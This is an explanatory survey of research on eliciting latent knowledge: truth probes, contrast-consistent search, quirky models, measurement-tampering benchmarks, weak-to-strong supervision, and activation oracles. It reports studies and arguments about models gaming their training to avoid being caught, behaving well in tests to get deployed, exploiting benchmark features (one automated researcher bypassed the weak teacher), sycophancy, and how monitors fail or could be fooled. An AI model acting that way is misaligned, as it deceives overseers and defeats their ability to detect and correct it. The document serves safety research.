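CCS recovered 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions. This is discouraging because its main advantage is supposed to be that it can learn from unlabelled hard questions. On one 7-billion-parameter model, mixing prompt templates with different wording lowered the average across methods from 63% to 41%, though the best probe lost only 4 points.

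The researchers also tried a simple form of anomaly detection, the approach ARC had proposed. For each question, they collected the probe scores from every layer and measured how far these lay from the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, even though it was built without any examples with Bob. A detector that reacted only to the new name would also do well, but the AUROC was lower on three datasets where the models hadn't learned to answer very differently for Bob. This suggests that the detector was responding to more than the name.

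The experiment is good evidence that a probe doesn't have to follow what the model says, but it can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or what a well-informed person would say. A probe that simulated Bob would have recovered none of the gap, but one that simulated Alice would have been right every time, because Alice makes no mistakes. In some datasets the prompt asks what the named person thinks. The hard questions involve larger numbers and smaller towns, so people can still work out or look up the answers.

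### Vaults with rigged sensors

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the closest experimental copy of the SmartVault, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Their program generates thousands of short Python snippets about a vault, which is a list that starts with a diamond in it. Code from a "protector" and a "robber" then changes the vault, and three measurements report its highest shine, its highest hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond.

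In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, then rewrites the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints the word "Diamond". All three measurements still look right after the robber takes the real diamond.

The researchers first train a model to predict the measurements, much as the vault's predictor forecasts its camera footage. They then give the detection methods two sets of examples. The trusted set uses only 29 simple kinds of action, which never make the measurements look right when the diamond is gone. The untrusted set adds 76 harder kinds, and its examples aren't labeled for tampering. The methods must distinguish real positives, where the diamond is safe, from fake positives, where it only looks safe.

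The obvious method is to train only on the trusted examples. Another method trains a probe to recognise conflicts between measurements when tampering has partly failed, such as when one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't. The hope is that the probe will also recognise successful tampering. ARC had also placed some hope in the inconsistencies that incomplete tampering produces.

Roger and colleagues built three other datasets with the same structure.

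| Dataset | What the measurements report | What is hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Shine, hardness and printed description | Whether the diamond is in the vault | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories | What an auditor would find in three checks | Whether an AI in the story really made its profit | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from the ceiling |
| Rewritten texts | Signs of three kinds of edit | Whether the original text met a certain condition | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from the ceiling |
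| Programs | Results of test cases | Whether the program is correct | No method closed much of the gap |

The ceiling is the performance of a model trained on the hidden labels. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the best methods came close to it on the diamonds, and in another that they did not.

On the stories, probes trained on trusted examples had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fake profits above real ones. In many of the untrusted stories, an AI made real money through hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't. A developer who relied on such a probe would have done better to reverse its answers, but could not have known this without labels.

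Checking programs is the most realistic of the four tasks, so the failure there is disappointing. It's also hard to interpret, because the model predicted even the test results poorly, and training on the hidden labels didn't make it accurate either.

A simulator of an owner who sees only the measurements would fail all four tests, because it would give the same answer for real and fake positives and score an AUROC of about 0.5. But a simulator of a programmer who reads the code could pass the diamond test, because Roger and colleagues wrote all 105 kinds of action by hand. None of the tampering relies on anything like the quirk of transistor physics in the 2021 game.

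### Weak models supervising strong ones

Experimenters can also replace the person with a less capable model instead of hiding information from the person. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers.

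The share of the gap recovered now compares accuracies. It is 0% if the large model is only as accurate as its supervisor, and 100% if it is as accurate as the copy. A model that learned to match the labels exactly would reproduce every mistake in them. The researchers hoped that the large model could already do each task and needed the labels only to learn which task the researchers wanted.

| Task | Ordinary training on weak labels | What helped |
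|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10% | First training the large model to predict the text of the conversations |

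The reward for confidence applies even when the large model disagrees with its label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, the reward raised the median share on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked well on all three tasks.

The large models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On the language benchmarks, stopping the training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more, but finding that moment required knowing the correct answers. However, larger models copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did.

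A perfect simulator of the small model would score 0%, so these results show that the large models weren't just simulating their supervisors. Burns and colleagues say this setup only partly captures the human-simulator problem. Their large models had learned from human writing, not from small models' outputs, so copying a person may be much easier for future models than copying a small model was for these. A simulator of a well-informed person would again have done well on the language benchmarks, because people know the right answers.

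Later theory makes this worry more precise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier proofs that the strong model improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. According to *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), the strong model's performance approaches the weak model's unless training is constrained. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long. If these results carry over to human supervisors, models that can predict human mistakes well are the most likely to learn them.

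In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much higher score on a small version of the problem. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on maths and 47% on coding. Their second-best recovered 75% on maths but made the coding results worse.

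The best method produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the ones it was developed on. Anthropic calls this an early trial of a single idea, and says the automated researchers tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they had. On maths problems, one of them ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. Anthropic disqualified that entry. The automated researchers could also submit each idea to a server that scored it using the correct answers, which would be impossible for questions that nobody can check.

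### Labels that a model makes for itself

Unsupervised elicitation avoids a supervisor's mistakes by using no outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of questions in whatever way makes the labels fit together best. They call the method internal coherence maximization (ICM), and it scores a set of labels D by

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

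The method calculates P by hiding each label in turn, showing the model all the others, and adding up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. The I term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true, and α sets the balance between P and I. P alone would reward giving every question the same label, and the I term helps to prevent this. The search starts with a few random labels, usually about eight, then adds or changes one label at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

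On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to maths problems, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. The most coherent set of answers has the shortest description under the pretrained model, so looking for coherence works like a preference for simple explanations. But here too, a widely shared false belief may be as simple as the truth.

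ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. A more worrying possibility is that the model represents the truth, but something else is more prominent.

### Anthropic's stress test

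In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, working with Anthropic, argue that earlier evaluations were too easy. Truth was usually the most prominent feature in the data, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. The researchers tested the methods on datasets they built to lack each of these properties.

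Each method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier task, or both, but had no information about which distracting features were present or how many examples were true. All the methods started from Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained to act as assistants.

- Prompting methods asked the model directly, or gave it examples with labels it had produced itself. The second approach is a much less expensive relative of ICM.
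- Unsupervised probes used CCS or the direction along which contrast pairs differ most.
- The easy-to-hard probe learned from Marks and Tegmark's labelled comparisons between numbers.
- Mixed methods trained one probe on both kinds of data, or let 128 or 256 probes vote.

Canavan and colleagues set the ceilings by using correct labels from the hard task itself, either to train a probe or to label the examples in a prompt. A method that scores below the ceiling missed something that was available in the same model.

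The researchers first added distractions to a maths task in which the model sees one right and one wrong solution. In one version, they added a statement to the prompt that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed them by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model.

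The methods did worse when the distraction occurred naturally in the data. One dataset contains political statements, labeled for whether each is factually correct and whether it leans left or right. When the prompt was about political leaning, all the methods tracked it. When the prompt was about factual correctness, nearly all of them still agreed more with the labels for political leaning. Only groups of probes built from the main directions of variation avoided this, and they had a similar problem with online comments. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked whether it was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit.

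An ordinary person reading the output might not notice anything wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had shown that CCS can pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth. In these results, prompting and probes trained on labelled easy examples have the same problem.

### Rare threats and questions without answers

Safety problems are usually rare, so a developer's unlabelled data may contain very few of them. Canavan and colleagues studied this situation using sequences of ten computer commands, where some sequences download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75.

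The easy-to-hard probe did better, scoring 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model after training only on comparisons between numbers. It scored 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The 0.87 is a striking result for easy-to-hard generalisation, but a probe might gain some of its score by recognising who wrote the commands. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the commands in the malicious ones.

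An uneven mix of right and wrong training examples didn't always hurt. On maths problems, the unsupervised probes did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when they were evenly mixed, but clearly worse when all were right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both imbalances to hurt performance, and they call the first result surprising.

The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be so, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should be confident about the maths and stay near the middle on the politics. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculate

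relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X).

G is the set of scores on the maths, X is an equal mixture of scores on the maths and the politics, and Var is the variance, which measures how widely scores spread. Suppose both sets have the same average, but the maths scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores a variance of 1. The mixture then has a variance of 2.5, of which the maths scores contribute 2, so the relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 80%. If the two sets have the same distribution, the relative confidence is 50%.

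Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with AUROCs above 0.8 on the maths. A probe trained with correct labels, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, handled both the maths and the political claims well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account, explains that some unsupervised methods had simply learned to tell maths from politics. The method that used the model's own labels classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

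Current methods can be just as confident on questions with no factual answer, which is a problem for Burns's plan to identify a model's own view by its confidence on questions people cannot answer. The political test is rather artificial, though, because the two kinds of question look so different.

A simulator of the professor would get half of the maths problems right, and a simulator of a committed liberal would fail the political test. A simulator of a careful fact-checker who can do school maths and read computer commands could pass every test. Most existing methods failed tests that such a simulator could have passed, so their failures don't depend on the hardest case in ELK.

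Combining the methods sometimes helped, but never reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, including weak-to-strong generalisation, and used fairly small models that had no reason to deceive anyone. Their main warning is that a developer who used one of these methods to look for lawbreaking that people would miss might have no sign that the method had stopped working until something went badly wrong.

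### A task on which models beat people

In one ICM experiment, Wen and colleagues used a task that people are bad at. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task was to pick the one more likely to be the man's. The correct answers came from the bloggers' self-reported gender, so they didn't depend on human judgment.

Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. ICM reached 80%, the same as training on the correct answers. Giving the model examples with the annotators' labels gave much lower accuracy.

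A simulator of those annotators would have scored only about 60%, so the experiment is a closer match for ELK than tests in which everyone involved could have worked out the answer. ICM's labels, which came from the model, were right more often than people were.

But the results from five annotators don't show how well a specialist in writing style could do. A better imitator that searches through familiar clues, such as topic and word choice, might also reach 80%. The posts had been available to researchers since 2006, so the model's training data may have included some of them, or discussions of the same patterns. The test also didn't reward the model for wrong answers.

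## Will the hard case arise, and why do the verdicts differ?

The blog-post task is one small area in which a model did better than the people labelling the same examples. The hard case in ELK goes much further, because the model knows things no expert could work out and may represent them in terms nobody would recognise. Christiano and colleagues never claimed that this case was certain to arise, but they thought that people who were optimistic about AI were relying on one of two hopes.

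One hope is that ELK is easy, however intelligent the system is. Training a model on questions that people are sure about might be enough to make it answer harder questions honestly. Or researchers might find another method that works in practice, perhaps by studying models' internals. Badly mismatched concepts would then never cause trouble.

The other hope is that developers will hold off on building superintelligent systems, for which ELK will be a problem, and train only weaker ones for a while. They would use techniques such as debate, which break a task into pieces people can understand. The weaker systems would then help people reach a safer position, for instance by solving alignment.

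Christiano and colleagues had met nobody willing to leave the problem unsolved for good. In their example, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania. People can't tell whether the factory is making tiny drones designed to kill everyone, but they keep trusting the systems. They argued that theoretical work could help with either hope, because it shows what to measure if a method might be failing and how far to trust techniques like debate.

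### Would a more capable model still use human concepts?

The first hope is more plausible if capable models keep using concepts that people share. Christiano and colleagues could recognise some of the computations in the language models of 2021, but there were many they couldn't. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to find, but also that some of the reasoning might be alien and that models might become harder to understand as they passed human ability. For example, an AI might make long-term forecasts from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual person wants or believes. It could still predict what people would say, so its answers in ordinary language might be such predictions rather than reports of its own view.

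John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, gives a reason to expect more familiar concepts. He argues that most details of a system have no effect far away from it, and that a small summary captures the details that do. The molecules of a gas, for instance, affect distant things almost entirely through quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any predictor with limited resources, whether a person or a neural network, would therefore tend to learn the same summaries. The diamond's location looks like such a summary. If Wentworth is right, most predictors would contain something close to it, and the honest reporter would stay short.

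Huh, Cheung and colleagues tested a related idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). For each item in a dataset, they found the items that one model places closest to it and checked how many of these another model also places close. Vision models that could do more tasks agreed with each other more, and better language models agreed more with vision models. However, agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open how much of the gap is noise. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) then showed that larger networks can score higher on such comparisons just because of their size. Correcting for size removed much of the apparent convergence, although the models still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

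Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with us. They may resemble each other because they learned from text and photographs that people produced.

Chess offers evidence about a system already far better than people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that separate the lines of play it prefers from worse ones. They kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that they could teach to another network. Four leading grandmasters solved more puzzles based on these concepts after studying AlphaZero's moves.

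The result is encouraging, since AlphaZero was trained without any human games and still developed concepts that people could learn. But Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that they couldn't teach to another network, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn. The experiment also involved only four players.

A system may have superhuman concepts that it never connects to language. *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) gives the example of the game-playing program MuZero. If a language model's knowledge were similarly disconnected from language, a truth probe could not detect it, even if every concept involved were familiar to humans.

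Few studies have directly measured whether stronger models become harder to read. Cooney's finding that detectors worked better on more capable models mildly supports the first hope. But it covers only models that lied because they were prompted to, and none of the tests involved questions beyond human knowledge.

For Christiano, understanding a model requires an explanation that predicts its behaviour. He points out that he could measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems by testing it, but couldn't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. A probe can still work on the same network, because it only needs one property to be easy to extract.

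Familiar concepts would also solve only part of the problem, because Friedl and colleagues' impossibility proof holds even when the AI and its developers share concepts. The first hope therefore requires the further assumption that training or probing tends to pick out the truth rather than a well-informed person's opinion.

### Christiano's estimate of 20–30%

In 2026 Christiano guessed a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He worries mostly that training will produce models that care about how their behaviour looks to whoever is scoring it, and gives little weight to the risk that models will have strange concepts.

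Developers can penalise bad behaviour when they see it. A model might respond by behaving well or by trying harder not to get caught, and either response can avoid the penalty. Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made the second response look more likely. A model with long-term goals of its own could be even harder to spot, because it would behave well in every test to get deployed.

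Researchers are trying to learn which details of training lead to better outcomes. Christiano considers this promising, but notes that very capable models might game their training regardless of those details, in which case all methods of this sort would fail together. That would weaken the argument that several imperfect safeguards are enough. Suppose each of three safeguards has a 20% chance of failing. All three would fail 0.8% of the time if the failures were independent, but up to 20% of the time if they shared a cause.

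Monitoring has a similar weakness. Even people who are optimistic about it usually expect it to stop working eventually, when people can neither recognise malicious behaviour that an AI adviser points out nor trust the adviser. This is the ELK problem with the adviser as the reporter, as in a situation Christiano describes where nobody can tell whether AI assistants are identifying real threats or raising false alarms.

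Better detection would help show that something is wrong, but developers might have no good response. They could retrain the model, which might teach it to hide the problem, or they could slow down. Christiano thinks even dramatic evidence of danger would probably not delay uncontrollable AI by four years. He counts most of the less ambitious work on models' internals, which would include probes, as either detection or the study of how training generalises, so his doubts apply to that work too.

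He is also doubtful about the second hope. If existing methods break down, he expects the remaining safeguards to give people months or years, but chaotic ones. AI systems would speed up research, but their conceptual work might still be optimised to look good in the short term, and people might not understand it quickly enough to rely on it. Anthropic's automated researchers are a small example of the problem, because their best method failed to help a larger model. They are also evidence for the hope, because they got much further than the two people who tried first.

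Christiano's estimate is a personal guess, not derived from a model or dataset. It is close to his overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, but he calls that a coincidence. The two could differ because developers might badly apply existing methods that are good enough in principle, or someone might find a replacement in time if those methods break down.

The figure is surprisingly optimistic for somebody who insists on the worst case, since it leaves a 70–80% chance that existing methods don't break down before that point. Burns was about as confident (75–80%) that future models would represent truth, if necessary with a little help from developers. The two estimates concern different questions, but they suggest that the two men differ less in their expectations than in their verdicts on each other's kind of research.

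### The argument over contrast-consistent search

In the interview *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*, Burns said that much theoretical work on alignment is hard to verify and in some ways "too worst case". He also thought that a lot of experimental work would not carry over to superhuman models. CCS was his attempt to avoid both problems.

Many people were delighted with it. A reviewer of Burns's essay wrote in January 2024 that OpenAI's alignment team had been very excited and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his pessimism about alignment, had called it "Very Dignified Work!". The reviewer had expected CCS to fail and was pleasantly surprised, but in hindsight thought that it "does not seem to be a particularly promising technique" for eliciting knowledge. Another commenter thought that many people had dramatically overrated the experiments but that the ideas behind them had held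 up well.

Burns acknowledges in his essay that the experiments don't show, among other things, that CCS would work on an actively deceptive model.

Roger ran further experiments in 2023 and concluded that "people often got a bit carried away". On some easy datasets, linear probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy, partly because the evaluation method never gives a probe a score below 50%. Roger therefore argued that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with guessing.

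Burns replied that CCS still looked much better than random probes. If accuracy rises from 75% to 95%, errors fall fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He and Roger agreed on the measurements but disagreed about how impressive they were.

They also disagreed about whether CCS had found the model's view of the truth. Roger ran CCS twenty times, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones so that it couldn't reuse their directions. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are at least twenty candidates for the model's beliefs, and more counting combinations of them, so picking the right one might be hard.

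Burns thought the twenty probes might all be giving the same answers. For example, suppose every true statement has activations (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Three probes that each read a different one of these numbers would point at right angles to each other but agree on every statement.

Another of Roger's results is consistent with this. When he removed the direction between the average true statement and the average false one, the accuracy of CCS and ordinary labelled probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature and that CCS was detecting parts of it, while Roger concluded that CCS locates the information poorly. Both could be right. To find out whether it matters which probe is used, researchers would have to compare the probes' answers on questions where truth and human opinion differ.

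Other critics objected to what CCS might do, regardless of its results so far. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that normalisation may not fully remove the difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No", so a probe could find that difference instead of truth. Burns replied by e-mail that the method also seemed to work in practice. The critic also noted that misleading prompts had lowered the accuracy of only one of the six models. CCS might have done well because the problem rarely arises, or the test might have been too weak to show how robust CCS is.

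The failures that Farquhar and colleagues later produced in experiments were harder to dismiss. Presenting their work in a talk, Vikrant Varma said that researchers would have to go beyond consistency, and suggested looking for differences between how a network represents truth and how it represents other features. An experimenter can therefore reject CCS as it stands because it picked up Alice's opinions, and a theorist can reject it because nothing in its loss ruled that out.

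### Quirky models and activation oracles

Mallen and colleagues trained correct answers into their quirky models. They considered this an advantage over the tests with rigged vaults, because a model that has learned the right answers is a better stand-in for a capable system that people need to oversee. Anyone studying such a model can be fairly sure that it contains that knowledge.

For a theorist, the same design is a weakness. The knowledge belongs to a character, Alice, so a probe that simulated her would score as well as one that tracked the truth.

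People who all judge methods by experiment disagree about activation oracles. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model they want to study, inserting activations from the original into the copy's own at an early layer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that the training set has roughly a million examples. In about 600,000 of these, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the point where the researchers took the activations. The right answers come from the text itself, so these examples can't teach the oracle to copy people's mistakes.

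The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four audits of models with planted secrets or flaws, though they had not been trained on activations from the altered models. They improved as the training data became larger and more varied. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the oracles as a promising complement to methods that analyse a network's computations.

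A group supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan then tried the released oracles on ordinary models and was disappointed by the results. In their most telling test, a language model received either a complete puzzle or one with a necessary fact missing. For example, the prompt might give a swimming pool's length and width, or only its floor area. The researchers made the model produce the same few neutral words in both conditions and gave the oracle the activations from those words. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing.

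The oracles also had trouble with sycophancy. Their AUROC for detecting answers the model had changed to please a user was 0.60 at best. An ordinary probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, although that score comes from the examples used to train it. On topics that Chinese models had learned to lie about, an oracle given no activations answered as well as or better than one given them. The oracle is itself a language model and had already learned the censored facts.

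That last failure resembles the one Christiano and colleagues imagined for the reporter in 2021. An oracle can give answers that sound well informed but use no information from the model it is supposed to describe. The researchers could detect this by removing the activations, but a reporter that read the activations only to predict what a person would conclude would pass that check.

The oracles were good at detecting a faint push on the model's activations. When the researchers steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected this before it showed in the text. Training a secret into a model may push its activations in a similar way, which could explain why the oracles did so well on the original audits. The two groups' results are therefore compatible, because they come from different kinds of model. The second group chose ordinary models because it considered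 planted secrets unrealistic.

Nanda's group called the outcome "a meaningful negative update" on the oracles in their current form, but was still optimistic about the general approach. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference version of the study, adds that the limitations "look fixable". Improvement has been slow so far. *Building better activation oracles* reports that a revised training method made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. In a discussion of the work, one of the original authors described hiding the text from the oracle as a bit of a "trick" for making easy training tasks hard, and wasn't sure how much more it could achieve.

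The table shows how the three methods fare under both standards. The middle column covers every model that training could produce, so one conceivable failure is enough to rule a method out. The last column covers the models researchers have tested, so only observed failures count.

| Method | All models that training could produce | Models at hand |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Fails: any yes-or-no feature can satisfy its loss | Mixed: one probe works across several ordinary datasets, but stray words and opinions can mislead it |
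| Probes on quirky models | Fails: a probe could follow a well-informed person and get the same score | Good: the best probe recovered 75% of the gap on Bob's hard questions |
| Activation oracles | Fails: an oracle could learn to say what a person would conclude | Mixed: strong on planted secrets, weak on several tasks with ordinary models |

All three methods fail in the middle column, regardless of the experimental results. They differ in the last column, so experimenters find it more useful for deciding what to try next.

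### What would change people's minds

Some of the disagreement is about what a method is for, which experiments can't settle. A theorist who wants a guarantee can accept all of these experimental results and still consider ELK unsolved. A developer who needs to catch more lies this year can use a probe even if they accept the impossibility proof.

But people justify their standards partly with predictions. Christiano and colleagues fear sudden failures, while pragmatists expect that they will usually see problems in time to respond. If methods weakened gradually as models improved, and developers could measure and repair the failures, the worst-case standard would still be coherent but less necessary. A method that worked on one generation of models and failed without any sign on the next would strengthen the case for that standard.

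The most useful evidence would come from questions on which experts are confidently wrong and a model is right. If probes trained on ordinary facts kept agreeing with the model's answers on such questions, over several generations of increasingly capable models, that ought to lower Christiano's 20–30% estimate, at least the part that comes from people being unable to recognise a real threat, though it wouldn't satisfy the worst-case standard.

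Experimenters would have reason to change their minds if the probe results matched the experts' views instead, while the model's successful predictions showed that it had more accurate information than they did. The finding would be most persuasive if nobody had built the model to behave this way and if the problem got worse as models became more capable. Nanda's team has already given up a favourite tool after disappointing results, so evidence of this kind can change what pragmatists do. Showing that a failure is conceivable probably wouldn't be enough, judging by Burns's reply to his critic.

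In his essay, Burns imagines a model that learns to predict news articles from their dates and becomes very good at predicting future ones. This example could become such a test. Researchers could train a probe on past events and record its answers about future ones, which nobody could label until later. Where experts had been confidently wrong, a probe that followed expert opinion would also be wrong. Researchers could then check the model's own forecasts of the later articles to see whether it had the correct answer.

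The test would need a model that forecasts better than experts on enough questions, and it would cover only facts that eventually become public. For example, it would miss a thief replacing the diamond behind a perfect screen, because no later article would report the theft.
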